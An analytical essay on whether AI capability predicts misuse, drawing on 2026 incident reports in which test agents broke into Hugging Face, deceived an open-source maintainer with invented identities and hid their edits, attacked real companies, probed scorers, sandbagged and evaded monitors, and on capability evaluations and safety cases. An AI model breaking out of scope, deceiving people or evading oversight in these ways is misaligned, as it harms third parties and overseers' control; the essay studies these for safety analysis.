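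Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, but the operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms. Scanning a network for weaknesses is lawful if the owner has asked for it, so whether the work was harmful depended partly on who the operators were, and they lied about that. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

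Outside experts questioned how much the AI had contributed. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that Anthropic's report included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations could use to check for the same attackers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to step in. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some researchers suspected a marketing tactic. Anthropic also had to correct its summary, which first said the attack made thousands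 of requests per second and now says it made thousands in total, often several per second.

Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed the agent, and that people had done it. He estimated that without the agent, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten. By his account, the agent allowed people who were already highly skilled to do more. The public evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which could see its own model's activity but not everything else the attackers did.

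### What depends on the people

Misuse makes premise 1 more useful, because a person can look for situations in which a rare output becomes likely. It also reduces the number of interactions that premise 3 requires, from millions to perhaps a few hundred. Its effect on premise 2 is mixed, because attackers learn from their failures and become more likely to succeed, but providers also learn and can ban accounts or improve filters. Premise 2 is strongest for models whose weights have been published, because the developer can't take these measures on copies that other people run.

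It is much harder to establish how many people are willing to do this. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure leaves out everyone Anthropic didn't catch, and it is a count of accounts, not people. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, Anthropic attributed more than 3,500 accounts to one alleged operation to copy Claude's capabilities. Intent can be unclear even when the provider can read the conversations. According to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, Anthropic couldn't always tell whether scientists using Claude for biological research had a legitimate purpose.

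Attackers appear to need less skill than they used to, at least for computer crime. CyberScoop (2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. This is again the company's own reading of cases it selected. Controlled trials, such as giving some laboratory novices AI help and others none, better measure how much skill a system supplies.

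Capability predicts misuse best when many people want to do the harm and need little besides text, as with fraudulent messages. When few people want to do the harm and they also need materials, equipment or practical experience, a capable model may not be enough. The Tribune reports that, according to Anthropic, a group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, and the test appears to have failed.

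## When an agent uses a capability to reach a goal

An agent can also take a dangerous action without being asked, because the action helps it finish its task. For example, if a login fails and a nearby file contains a powerful key, using the key is an obvious next step, and the model may give that step a high probability. In most sessions the agent meets no obstacle or has no key within reach, so the same action would achieve nothing and its probability may be practically zero.

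A goal here is the result that an agent's steps tend to bring about. Like "tried" in the definition of capability, the word doesn't imply that the agent wishes for anything. The practical test is to block the agent's route to the result. An agent that pursues a goal looks for another route to the same result, which it would have no tendency to do if its earlier steps came only from an unlucky draw of tokens.

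### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a uniform agent deletes a database in 3 sessions out of a million, whatever the session is about. A situational agent does so only when it is stuck on a task and can reach a powerful key. Both conditions hold in one session in 100,000, and the agent then deletes the database 30 percent of the time. Thirty percent of 1 in 100,000 is 3 in a million, so the two agents have the same average rate.

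| | Uniform agent | Situational agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deletions in 10 million mixed sessions | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of seeing a deletion in 1,000 mixed test sessions | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Chance of seeing one in 20 tests of the risky situation | 0.006% | 99.9% |
| Expected deletions if that situation becomes ten times as common | 30 | 300 |
| Expected deletions if nobody leaves a key in reach | 30 | 0 |

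The average predicts very little beyond the total over a large, unchanging mixture of sessions. If the situational agent got stuck with a key in reach once a day, the company using it would lose a database every three or four days, while a company that keeps its keys locked away would never lose one. With the uniform agent, used once a day, either company would take about 900 years on average to lose a database.

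Random testing hardly ever finds either risk, but anyone who guesses the right situation can find the situational agent's risk in an afternoon. A vendor can also remove that risk without modifying the model, by changing what the agent can access, or multiply it by selling the agent for harder work. Real agents presumably fall between these two types, but in the incidents of 2026 they were much closer to the situational agent.

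### How training can reward a forbidden route

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to a high score more likely. If forbidden steps lead to a high score, training makes those more likely too. Researchers call this problem reward hacking.

OpenAI gave examples in an August 2026 technical report on an intrusion by its own agents. One agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a weakness that let it reach the original, copied the answer and received the reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but couldn't set the time on the page it was using. It explored the computer until it had full control, then changed the time directly. This kind of probing became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed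 to the model mainly responsible for the intrusion. The model's propensity was therefore changing during training, along with its capability.

Most of the cheating that OpenAI found was mild, such as looking up an answer on a public website. OpenAI also points out that users often want shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the line between acceptable shortcuts and cheating in training.

Repeated attempts also add risk, and an agent that never gives up runs most of that risk on tasks it can't do. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 1 percent chance of leading the agent out of bounds. If the agent solves the task on its tenth attempt, the chance that it has gone out of bounds is about 10 percent. If the task has no solution and the agent makes 300 attempts, the chance is 95 percent.

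### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, where an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but all the agents could install software from the same internal server.

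The agents used that server to leave messages for one another, then found a flaw in it that let them reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials that users had left exposed online. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

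METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the records of about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

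A uniform rate of 3 in a million would have produced 0.3 participants among 100,000 agents. In fact, a few percent of all the agents took part at most, but more than 90 percent did among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Participation among agents on the board had been about 20 percent until one of them showed that there was a way in. The agents' choices were not independent, because one agent's output became part of the others' context.

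The difficulty of the task mattered just as much. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

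The agents had worked out how to reconstruct the secret strings, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and reject an answer they had obtained the wrong way. METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts (an agent could have several reasons). As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others.

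The agents' pursuit of a goal, rather than chance, explains why they kept changing methods, why they divided up the work, and why most of them had started with tasks they couldn't do. For the most part, they didn't misunderstand the scope either. The instructions named the only permitted route, and METR concludes that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They were, however, mistaken about how OpenAI would score them.

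METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read the records, and they expect that it made errors they didn't catch. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account before publication, although METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note.

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's own chronology shows that its parts were already familiar. Agents in training were leaving notes on the shared server by 12 May and had used it to reach the internet by 26 May. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were using the server as a message board, and the staff decided that the test didn't need to stop.

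### Deception in the service of a task

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. It counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs.

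Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, which by the rule of three is compatible with a combined rate of up to about 7 percent.

The rate for Mythos 5 is 21 percent, but the nine runs were not all independent. One agent left accounts and public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the researchers describing "a few connected behaviors".

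In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented several people and posed as them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

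The agents acted this way partly because they misunderstood what they were allowed to do. OpenAI explained that the prompt for these runs identified the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits, but didn't say how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed. Each step of the deception also makes sense as a way of getting the code approved, and the agent adapted when it met resistance, as we would expect if it were pursuing a goal.

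It is less clear whether the agent thought the maintainer was a real person. AISI calls the evidence mixed, and Willison quotes a passage from its technical paper that describes the point as uncertain. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, the episode is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real, though the maintainer would have received the same messages either way.

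### Agents that took real systems for simulated ones

Anthropic's incidents began much more clearly with a false belief. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cyber tests in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into real systems in six of those tests, affecting three organisations in total. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also did not limit where the models could look for the secret they had to find.

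Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised the system as real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Its reasoning noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then settled on the view that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
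- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' training. That is a fair description of the initial break-ins, because someone had told the models to attack and wrongly assured them that nothing outside was real. It is a poor description of the Opus 4.7 runs, because the model carried on after recognising a production system. The Mythos 5 case is hard to classify. The model had a false belief, but it reached that belief by explaining away its own doubts, and the conclusion happened to let it continue. Anthropic says that, whatever the model believed, the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

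The record of a single run isn't enough to tell whether a model made an honest mistake or a convenient one. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the run many times in a sealed copy of the internet, telling the model in half the runs that the outside systems are real, and comparing how often it stops. If it almost always stopped when told this, the original failure would have been mostly a factual mistake. Anthropic did no such experiment before publishing, and it warns against treating the three incidents as a controlled comparison of its models.

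OpenAI had a very similar accident. Axios reports that OpenAI's models, also during tests by Irregular, got internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The rate could have been much higher among runs in which the connection was open and the intended target was out of reach, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those there were. If there were 60, the rate among them was 10 percent.

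### How much the rate depends on the test

Tests of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, gave mixed results. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Socket, a company that sells software security, quotes OpenAI's figures for how often its models went beyond the target they were authorised to attack. The rate fell from 48 percent for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to zero for Astra. But Socket points out that OpenAI's system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests, also covers independent evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software.

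Both results can be correct, since a model may stay within bounds in one kind of test and not in another. It also matters whether a test counts attempts or successes, because successes depend on skill as well as propensity. A model that becomes more skilled can complete more forbidden attacks even if it attempts fewer. Suppose one agent attempts an attack in 40 percent of runs and succeeds in a quarter of those attempts, while another attempts it in 30 percent of runs and always succeeds. The first completes the attack in 10 percent of runs and the second in 30 percent.

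GPT-5.6 Sol also appears in AISI's earlier study of cheating, which covered out-of-scope actions as well as prohibited ones. As Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports, every model in that study attempted to cheat at least some of the time. Taken together, the three tests with published rates give very different figures for Sol:

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Model compared with it |
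|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating in cyber tests | 12.6% | Mythos Preview, 7.8% |
| Runs with unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% (1 of 35) | Mythos 5, 21% (9 of 43) |
| Going beyond the authorised target, by OpenAI's measure | 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |

Each number in the Sol column measures the model's propensity to break out of bounds in a certain kind of task, with certain instructions and permissions, so none of them is its overall propensity.

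The software around a model can matter even more than the choice of model. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its scope during ExploitGym tasks. In OpenAI's experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the same model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the company's commercial coding agent. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own product.

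The OpenAI safety overview for Astra also reports that, in tests in realistic browsing and office environments, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get round controls. An office manager would care more about this finding than about the simulated attacks, which would probably matter more to a software maintainer.

### What the counts leave out

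The best-documented incidents all come from tests that asked an agent to break into something. In those tests, a forbidden attack is very similar to the assigned one. An agent that prepares invoices would have to depart much further from its work to attack a stranger's server. The accident at PocketOS shows that an agent can also exceed its limits in ordinary use when it meets an obstacle and has a key within reach, but without a count of uneventful sessions, it doesn't show how often this happens.

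The testers had also removed protections that customers normally have, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI later found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky commands, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face records it tested, though by then OpenAI knew what to look for. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

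These features make the rates too high to apply to ordinary use, but the number of known incidents is probably too low. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it reviewed old records, some months after the earliest one. AISI had not set up monitoring of the agents as they worked, and discovered its incident through general security monitoring. The published figures are not enough to work out how far these errors cancel out.

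The agents also got their opportunity in different ways. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic and Irregular gave it by mistake. OpenAI had tried to withhold it, but its agents got it through a previously unknown flaw. An agent good enough at breaking into systems can create its own opportunities. This is one of the better reasons to worry about capability itself, because an agent may be able to reach more than its company has permitted.

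### Capabilities that agents left unused

The agents in these incidents could have done much more than they did. At Hugging Face they had administrator-level access to one group of servers, which would normally be enough to delete or corrupt data. OpenAI's summary of the intrusion lists access and copying, but no destruction. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Deleting the data would not have helped the agents learn anything about the scorer.

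AISI's agents deceived a stranger, but none tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems. Anthropic found no run in which Claude copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. OpenAI's agents put great effort into falsifying their records to fool an automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. None of these reports describes an agent that tried to make a weapon or attack a power grid on its own initiative.

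AISI also tested directly whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. According to a summary by Nexairi, it found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research and AISI attached significant caveats to the result. A model that can write working code can also write code with a hidden fault, so the models didn't lack the ability. They may never have been in a situation where sabotage would have helped them reach a goal.

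That last possibility makes a clean record less reassuring. The situational agent in the example above would get through most test programmes without deleting anything. If a capability is useless for the tasks agents do today, the fact that they haven't used it is little evidence of what will happen when someone sets a task for which it is useful.

### Why "every sequence is possible" explains so little

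The premise that a model can produce any sequence of tokens applies equally to an agent that breaks into Hugging Face, one that deletes everything it finds there, and one that abandons the task to do something unrelated. The actual agents were much more selective, and went after information about the scorer because they believed they needed it to pass. The premise doesn't explain the 47-fold difference between solved and unsolved tasks, or the hundredfold drop under a different harness.

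Changing the sampling would probably not have prevented the intrusion either. Truncation removes only unlikely tokens, and an agent on the message board was likely to join the attack. Even greedy decoding might well have produced a similar attack. Solvable tasks, a separate package server for each agent, or an earlier response to the June alert could each have made a difference.

The record supports a narrower version of the claim. An agent that is stuck on a task may well use a capability it has if that would help and it can reach the means to do so, even if its instructions forbid it. This may happen within days, without the enormous numbers that the argument from chance requires. There is good evidence of agents breaking into computers in this way, and deceiving people in the process, at least in tests with the usual safeguards off, but little evidence for most other dangerous capabilities.

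This version of the claim leaves room for prevention, because a forecast has to start with the tasks the agent is given. A company that wants to know whether its agent will misuse a key can give the agent a task it can't finish, put a harmless copy of the key within reach, and see what the agent does. If the agent misuses the key 30 percent of the time in that situation, twenty trials will almost certainly include at least one case.

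## What capability evaluations of frontier models infer

A company can test an agent's propensity, or what it tends to do, by giving it an impossible task and a harmless copy of a key. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, have concentrated on testing capability. Before they release a model, they check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, and if it couldn't, they conclude that it won't.

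Capability evaluations rely on the principle that a system will not do what it cannot do. This is close to a truism, since it is equivalent to saying that a system can do whatever it does. The claim that AI systems will eventually use their dangerous capabilities is the converse, that a system will do whatever it can do. The principle gives no reason to accept the converse. For example, someone who can't read Greek won't translate Homer this evening, but most people who can read Greek won't translate him either.

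The principle is attractive because applying it requires no information about propensity. A developer who shows that a model can't help with a weapon doesn't have to predict what millions of users will ask for, or what an agent will do when it gets stuck. But if the test shows that the model can help, that result alone doesn't support any conclusion about whether it will.

A developer who argues that a system cannot carry out an attack also has to show more than that it would usually fail. Few people would call an agent capable of an attack that it completes once in 100 attempts, but with enough attempts it would be likely to succeed. The developer therefore has to show that the success rate is low enough to make a success unlikely across all the attempts that people and agents will make. The claim that AI systems will eventually use their dangerous capabilities relies on repetition, which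 also weakens the argument that a system is safe because it isn't good enough.

### How developers run the tests

Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out much of the approach in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in 2023. They proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities, and test separately whether a model tends to use its capabilities for harm. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published early capability tests that they had run on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, computer security, a model's ability to spread copies of itself, and its ability to reason about itself. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities, but some early warning signs.

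Meta's tests of Code World Model, a fairly small programming model, show how this works. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) starts from the disasters Meta wants to prevent, such as an automated attack that takes over a company network protected according to best practice. Meta couldn't try this on a real company, so it used proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that a system capable of the real attack should be able to do. They included 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions and ten practice machines built for people learning to break into computers.

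The testers put each model in a simple harness with two tools and gave it ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 competition challenges, and the three other open models tested solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of the ten practice machines, even though the testers described the weaknesses and supplied the result of any step that a model failed. Meta rated the risk as moderate and published Code World Model's weights.

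Two arguments support that decision. First, a model that can't break into one practice machine with that much help almost certainly can't take over a defended corporate network, so the results are good evidence that this one can't either. Second, the comparison with other models suggests that publishing this one adds little risk, because people could already download models about as capable. The second argument would hold even if all four models were dangerous.

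Ten failed attempts at a challenge only loosely limit how high a model's success rate could be. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts fails all ten about 60 percent of the time, so testers would probably record the challenge as unsolved. An attacker who ran the same model 100 times would have a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success. Failures across many different challenges are stronger evidence, because a model with a useful level of skill would probably solve at least some of them.

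### What happens at a threshold

Developers decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous enough to require extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns help with making weapons that already exist. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes CB-2 as the ability to replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon.

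Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and treated it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September it also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and, according to its public test summary, gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

A developer can act before it is certain that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, after more tests. Under this approach, a developer adds safeguards unless it has evidence that a capability is absent, whether or not it believes the model will attack anyone.

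### Why a failed test does not prove inability

One success in a fair test shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't bring out, or "elicit", the ability.

A capability score describes how a model performs under particular test conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings, tools and computing budget among the background conditions that an evaluation should specify. Meta gave its models only two basic tools and warned that richer ones might have brought out more ability. Refusals can also make a score understate a model's ability. One of the comparison models, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes described how to solve a challenge in general terms without carrying out the steps. Meta thinks this may help explain why it solved none of the hardest competition challenges.

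Testers can reduce these problems by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the task itself. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) regard fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best elicitation method then available. If a model still fails after such training, they consider this strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least with the strategies the demonstrations cover.

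Meta didn't fine-tune its model to be harmful, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for a model whose weights anyone can download, since one expert could retrain it and share the result. Meta acknowledges that such training would be valuable and says it intends to explore it.

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but it affects how much a developer can infer from a low score. The score is evidence of inability only if the model wasn't sandbagging, so even an argument about capability requires some information about propensity.

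### A high score is not a measure of harm

Even a score that accurately reflects a model's knowledge may not show how much the model would help a person in a laboratory. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Of the novices with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone.

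The models had done well on written biology tests, so the trial shows that test scores can be a poor guide to practical help. The models may still have helped, though. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, and a trial with numbers this small could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The group with language models also had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones might well help novices more.

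The participants were also novices, whereas a threshold such as CB-2 concerns experts with money and equipment, who might benefit from a model in different ways. In terms of the earlier misuse calculation, the trial measured how much AI help raises the share of willing people who can do harm, but only for novices and one set of tasks.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers can use test results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants and other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades. Clymer and colleagues divide the arguments that an AI developer could make into four kinds:

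- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the system couldn't cause one with the existing safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one, but reliably behaves in a way that doesn't.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge that the system is safe.

In their account, a full inability argument has six steps:

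1. Testers identify the strategies by which users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them.
2. They design proxy tasks that the system would have to manage in order to carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning.
4. The fine-tuning was good enough to bring out the ability if it was there.
5. The system will remain unable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
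6. The testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real users and the system would be.

Clymer and colleagues warn that the last step is hard to defend because testers are unlikely to think of every strategy. For example, a user might combine the model with new software that makes it much more effective. The fifth step is especially difficult for models with published weights because people can keep improving their copies for years. A developer that runs its own model can limit the argument to a fixed period and then repeat the tests.

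*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on models' inability to cause unacceptable harm, because methods for testing this were relatively well established. It also predicted that if capabilities kept growing, developers would eventually have to argue instead that models wouldn't use their capabilities to cause such harm. They would be making that argument about more dangerous models, with methods that nobody had tested in the real world.

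Specialists in safety engineering have since criticised how AI researchers borrowed the idea of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the AI versions mostly rely on the developer having tested the finished model and found no problem. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that a clean test is only one part of the argument for their safety. They want a developer to begin its safety case at the design stage and continue it until the model leaves service. The safety case would list the hazards, what the developer did about each one, which risks remain, and who has accepted them.

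This criticism is particularly relevant to claims that a model lacks a capability. Suppose two models get the same failing score on a biology test, one because its developer removed dangerous material from the training data, and the other for unknown reasons. There is more reason to expect the first model to fail under other prompts too. The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because engineers can usually explain why an engine withstands a given load, while AI developers can't trace most of a model's abilities to particular design decisions. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect mathematical verification to be difficult for networks this complex.

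### When a developer can no longer argue inability

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could no longer argue that its model was incapable of dangerous computer attacks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

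OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra combined several new flaws in a well-protected browser, so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer.

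OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so its case for release has to rest on something other than the model being unable to cause severe harm. OpenAI considers two ways such harm could happen, a malicious person using the model and the model taking a harmful action that nobody authorised. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's evidence combines control and trustworthiness.

OpenAI tries to prevent malicious use by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering what gets through, and initially limiting the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. In its tests with prompts designed to get round the refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Refusals alone would still not be enough. If somebody tried ten such prompts, and each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be about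 59 percent. The filters and account monitoring therefore have to stop most of the misuse that gets past the refusals.

The evidence about unauthorised actions comes from tests of propensity. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents were working on when they broke into Hugging Face, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding system. Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. In another test, an automatic reviewer had just blocked an action, and Astra never used a badly configured system to get round the block. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol.

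By the rule of three, even 300 independent trials without an attempt would be consistent with an attempt rate of up to 1 percent. Independent evaluators did see Astra attempt simulated attacks in other settings. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card now states that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the results together with evidence that the model can recognise tests.

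The monitors are a second layer of protection if the model misbehaves, but they rely partly on its written reasoning, which has become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. In these tests, too, someone had told the model to evade monitoring. The results show that control over Astra depends partly on its propensity to cooperate, which is a reason not to count the monitors and the model's good behaviour as independent protections.

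OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, but its announcement gives no probability. Clymer and colleagues would require a developer to estimate that the risk over the period of use is below some limit, such as 0.1 percent. None of the published tests gives a direct way to calculate that risk. They do give substantial reasons to expect Astra to cause less harm than an equally capable model without the training and safeguards. Someone who judged the risk from capability alone would ignore those reasons.

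Anthropic no longer argues that its leading models are unable to help with existing chemical and biological weapons, and relies on protections instead. It still argues that they are unable to help with novel ones. Supporting that argument takes more and more work, because the tests have to determine whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 points out how much Anthropic depends on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, at least two model releases before the one they were assessing.

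Anthropic assessed the risk of Opus 5 causing harm on its own initiative as very low, based on both its capability and its behaviour. The model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic had assessed this risk as very low too, and it showed no new worrying tendencies.

### Whether capability alone is a significant risk

Some people would reply that this work on propensity is unnecessary, because a system's ability to scheme creates a significant risk by itself, whatever the system has done so far. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the system's developers don't want.

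Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI respond to this objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They agree that a capability for harm creates a risk even without a propensity for it, but they consider it a risk "of a different order", because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. They also reject the assumption that a propensity to scheme will grow as models become more capable. They write that nobody knows how capability and propensity are related, so researchers have to test for each separately.

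Their reply is convincing about systems that act on their own initiative. By OpenAI's measures, Astra is more capable than Sol but less inclined to exceed its limits, so that inclination doesn't always increase with capability. The reply doesn't work for misuse, where a model that refuses some instructions is safer because a fully compliant one also does what a criminal tells it.

A system that is good at scheming might also be good at hiding a propensity to scheme. If so, tests of its behaviour would become less informative as its capability grew, and a cautious developer might have to base its decisions on what the system can do because it couldn't trust any other evidence. That would be a reason to prepare for what the system can do, but it wouldn't be evidence that the system has the propensity.

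*Lessons from a Chimp* is mostly about the quality of the evidence. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who taught sign language to apes reported striking individual successes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then systematically recorded his own chimpanzee's signing. He found that trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs, and that the chimpanzee's longest "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

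Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. They accept that the model o3 cheated, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. In a well-known experiment where a model blackmailed an employee, the researchers had left it no other way to reach its goal. Such a result shows that the model can blackmail someone, but gives little idea of how often it would do so in other situations.

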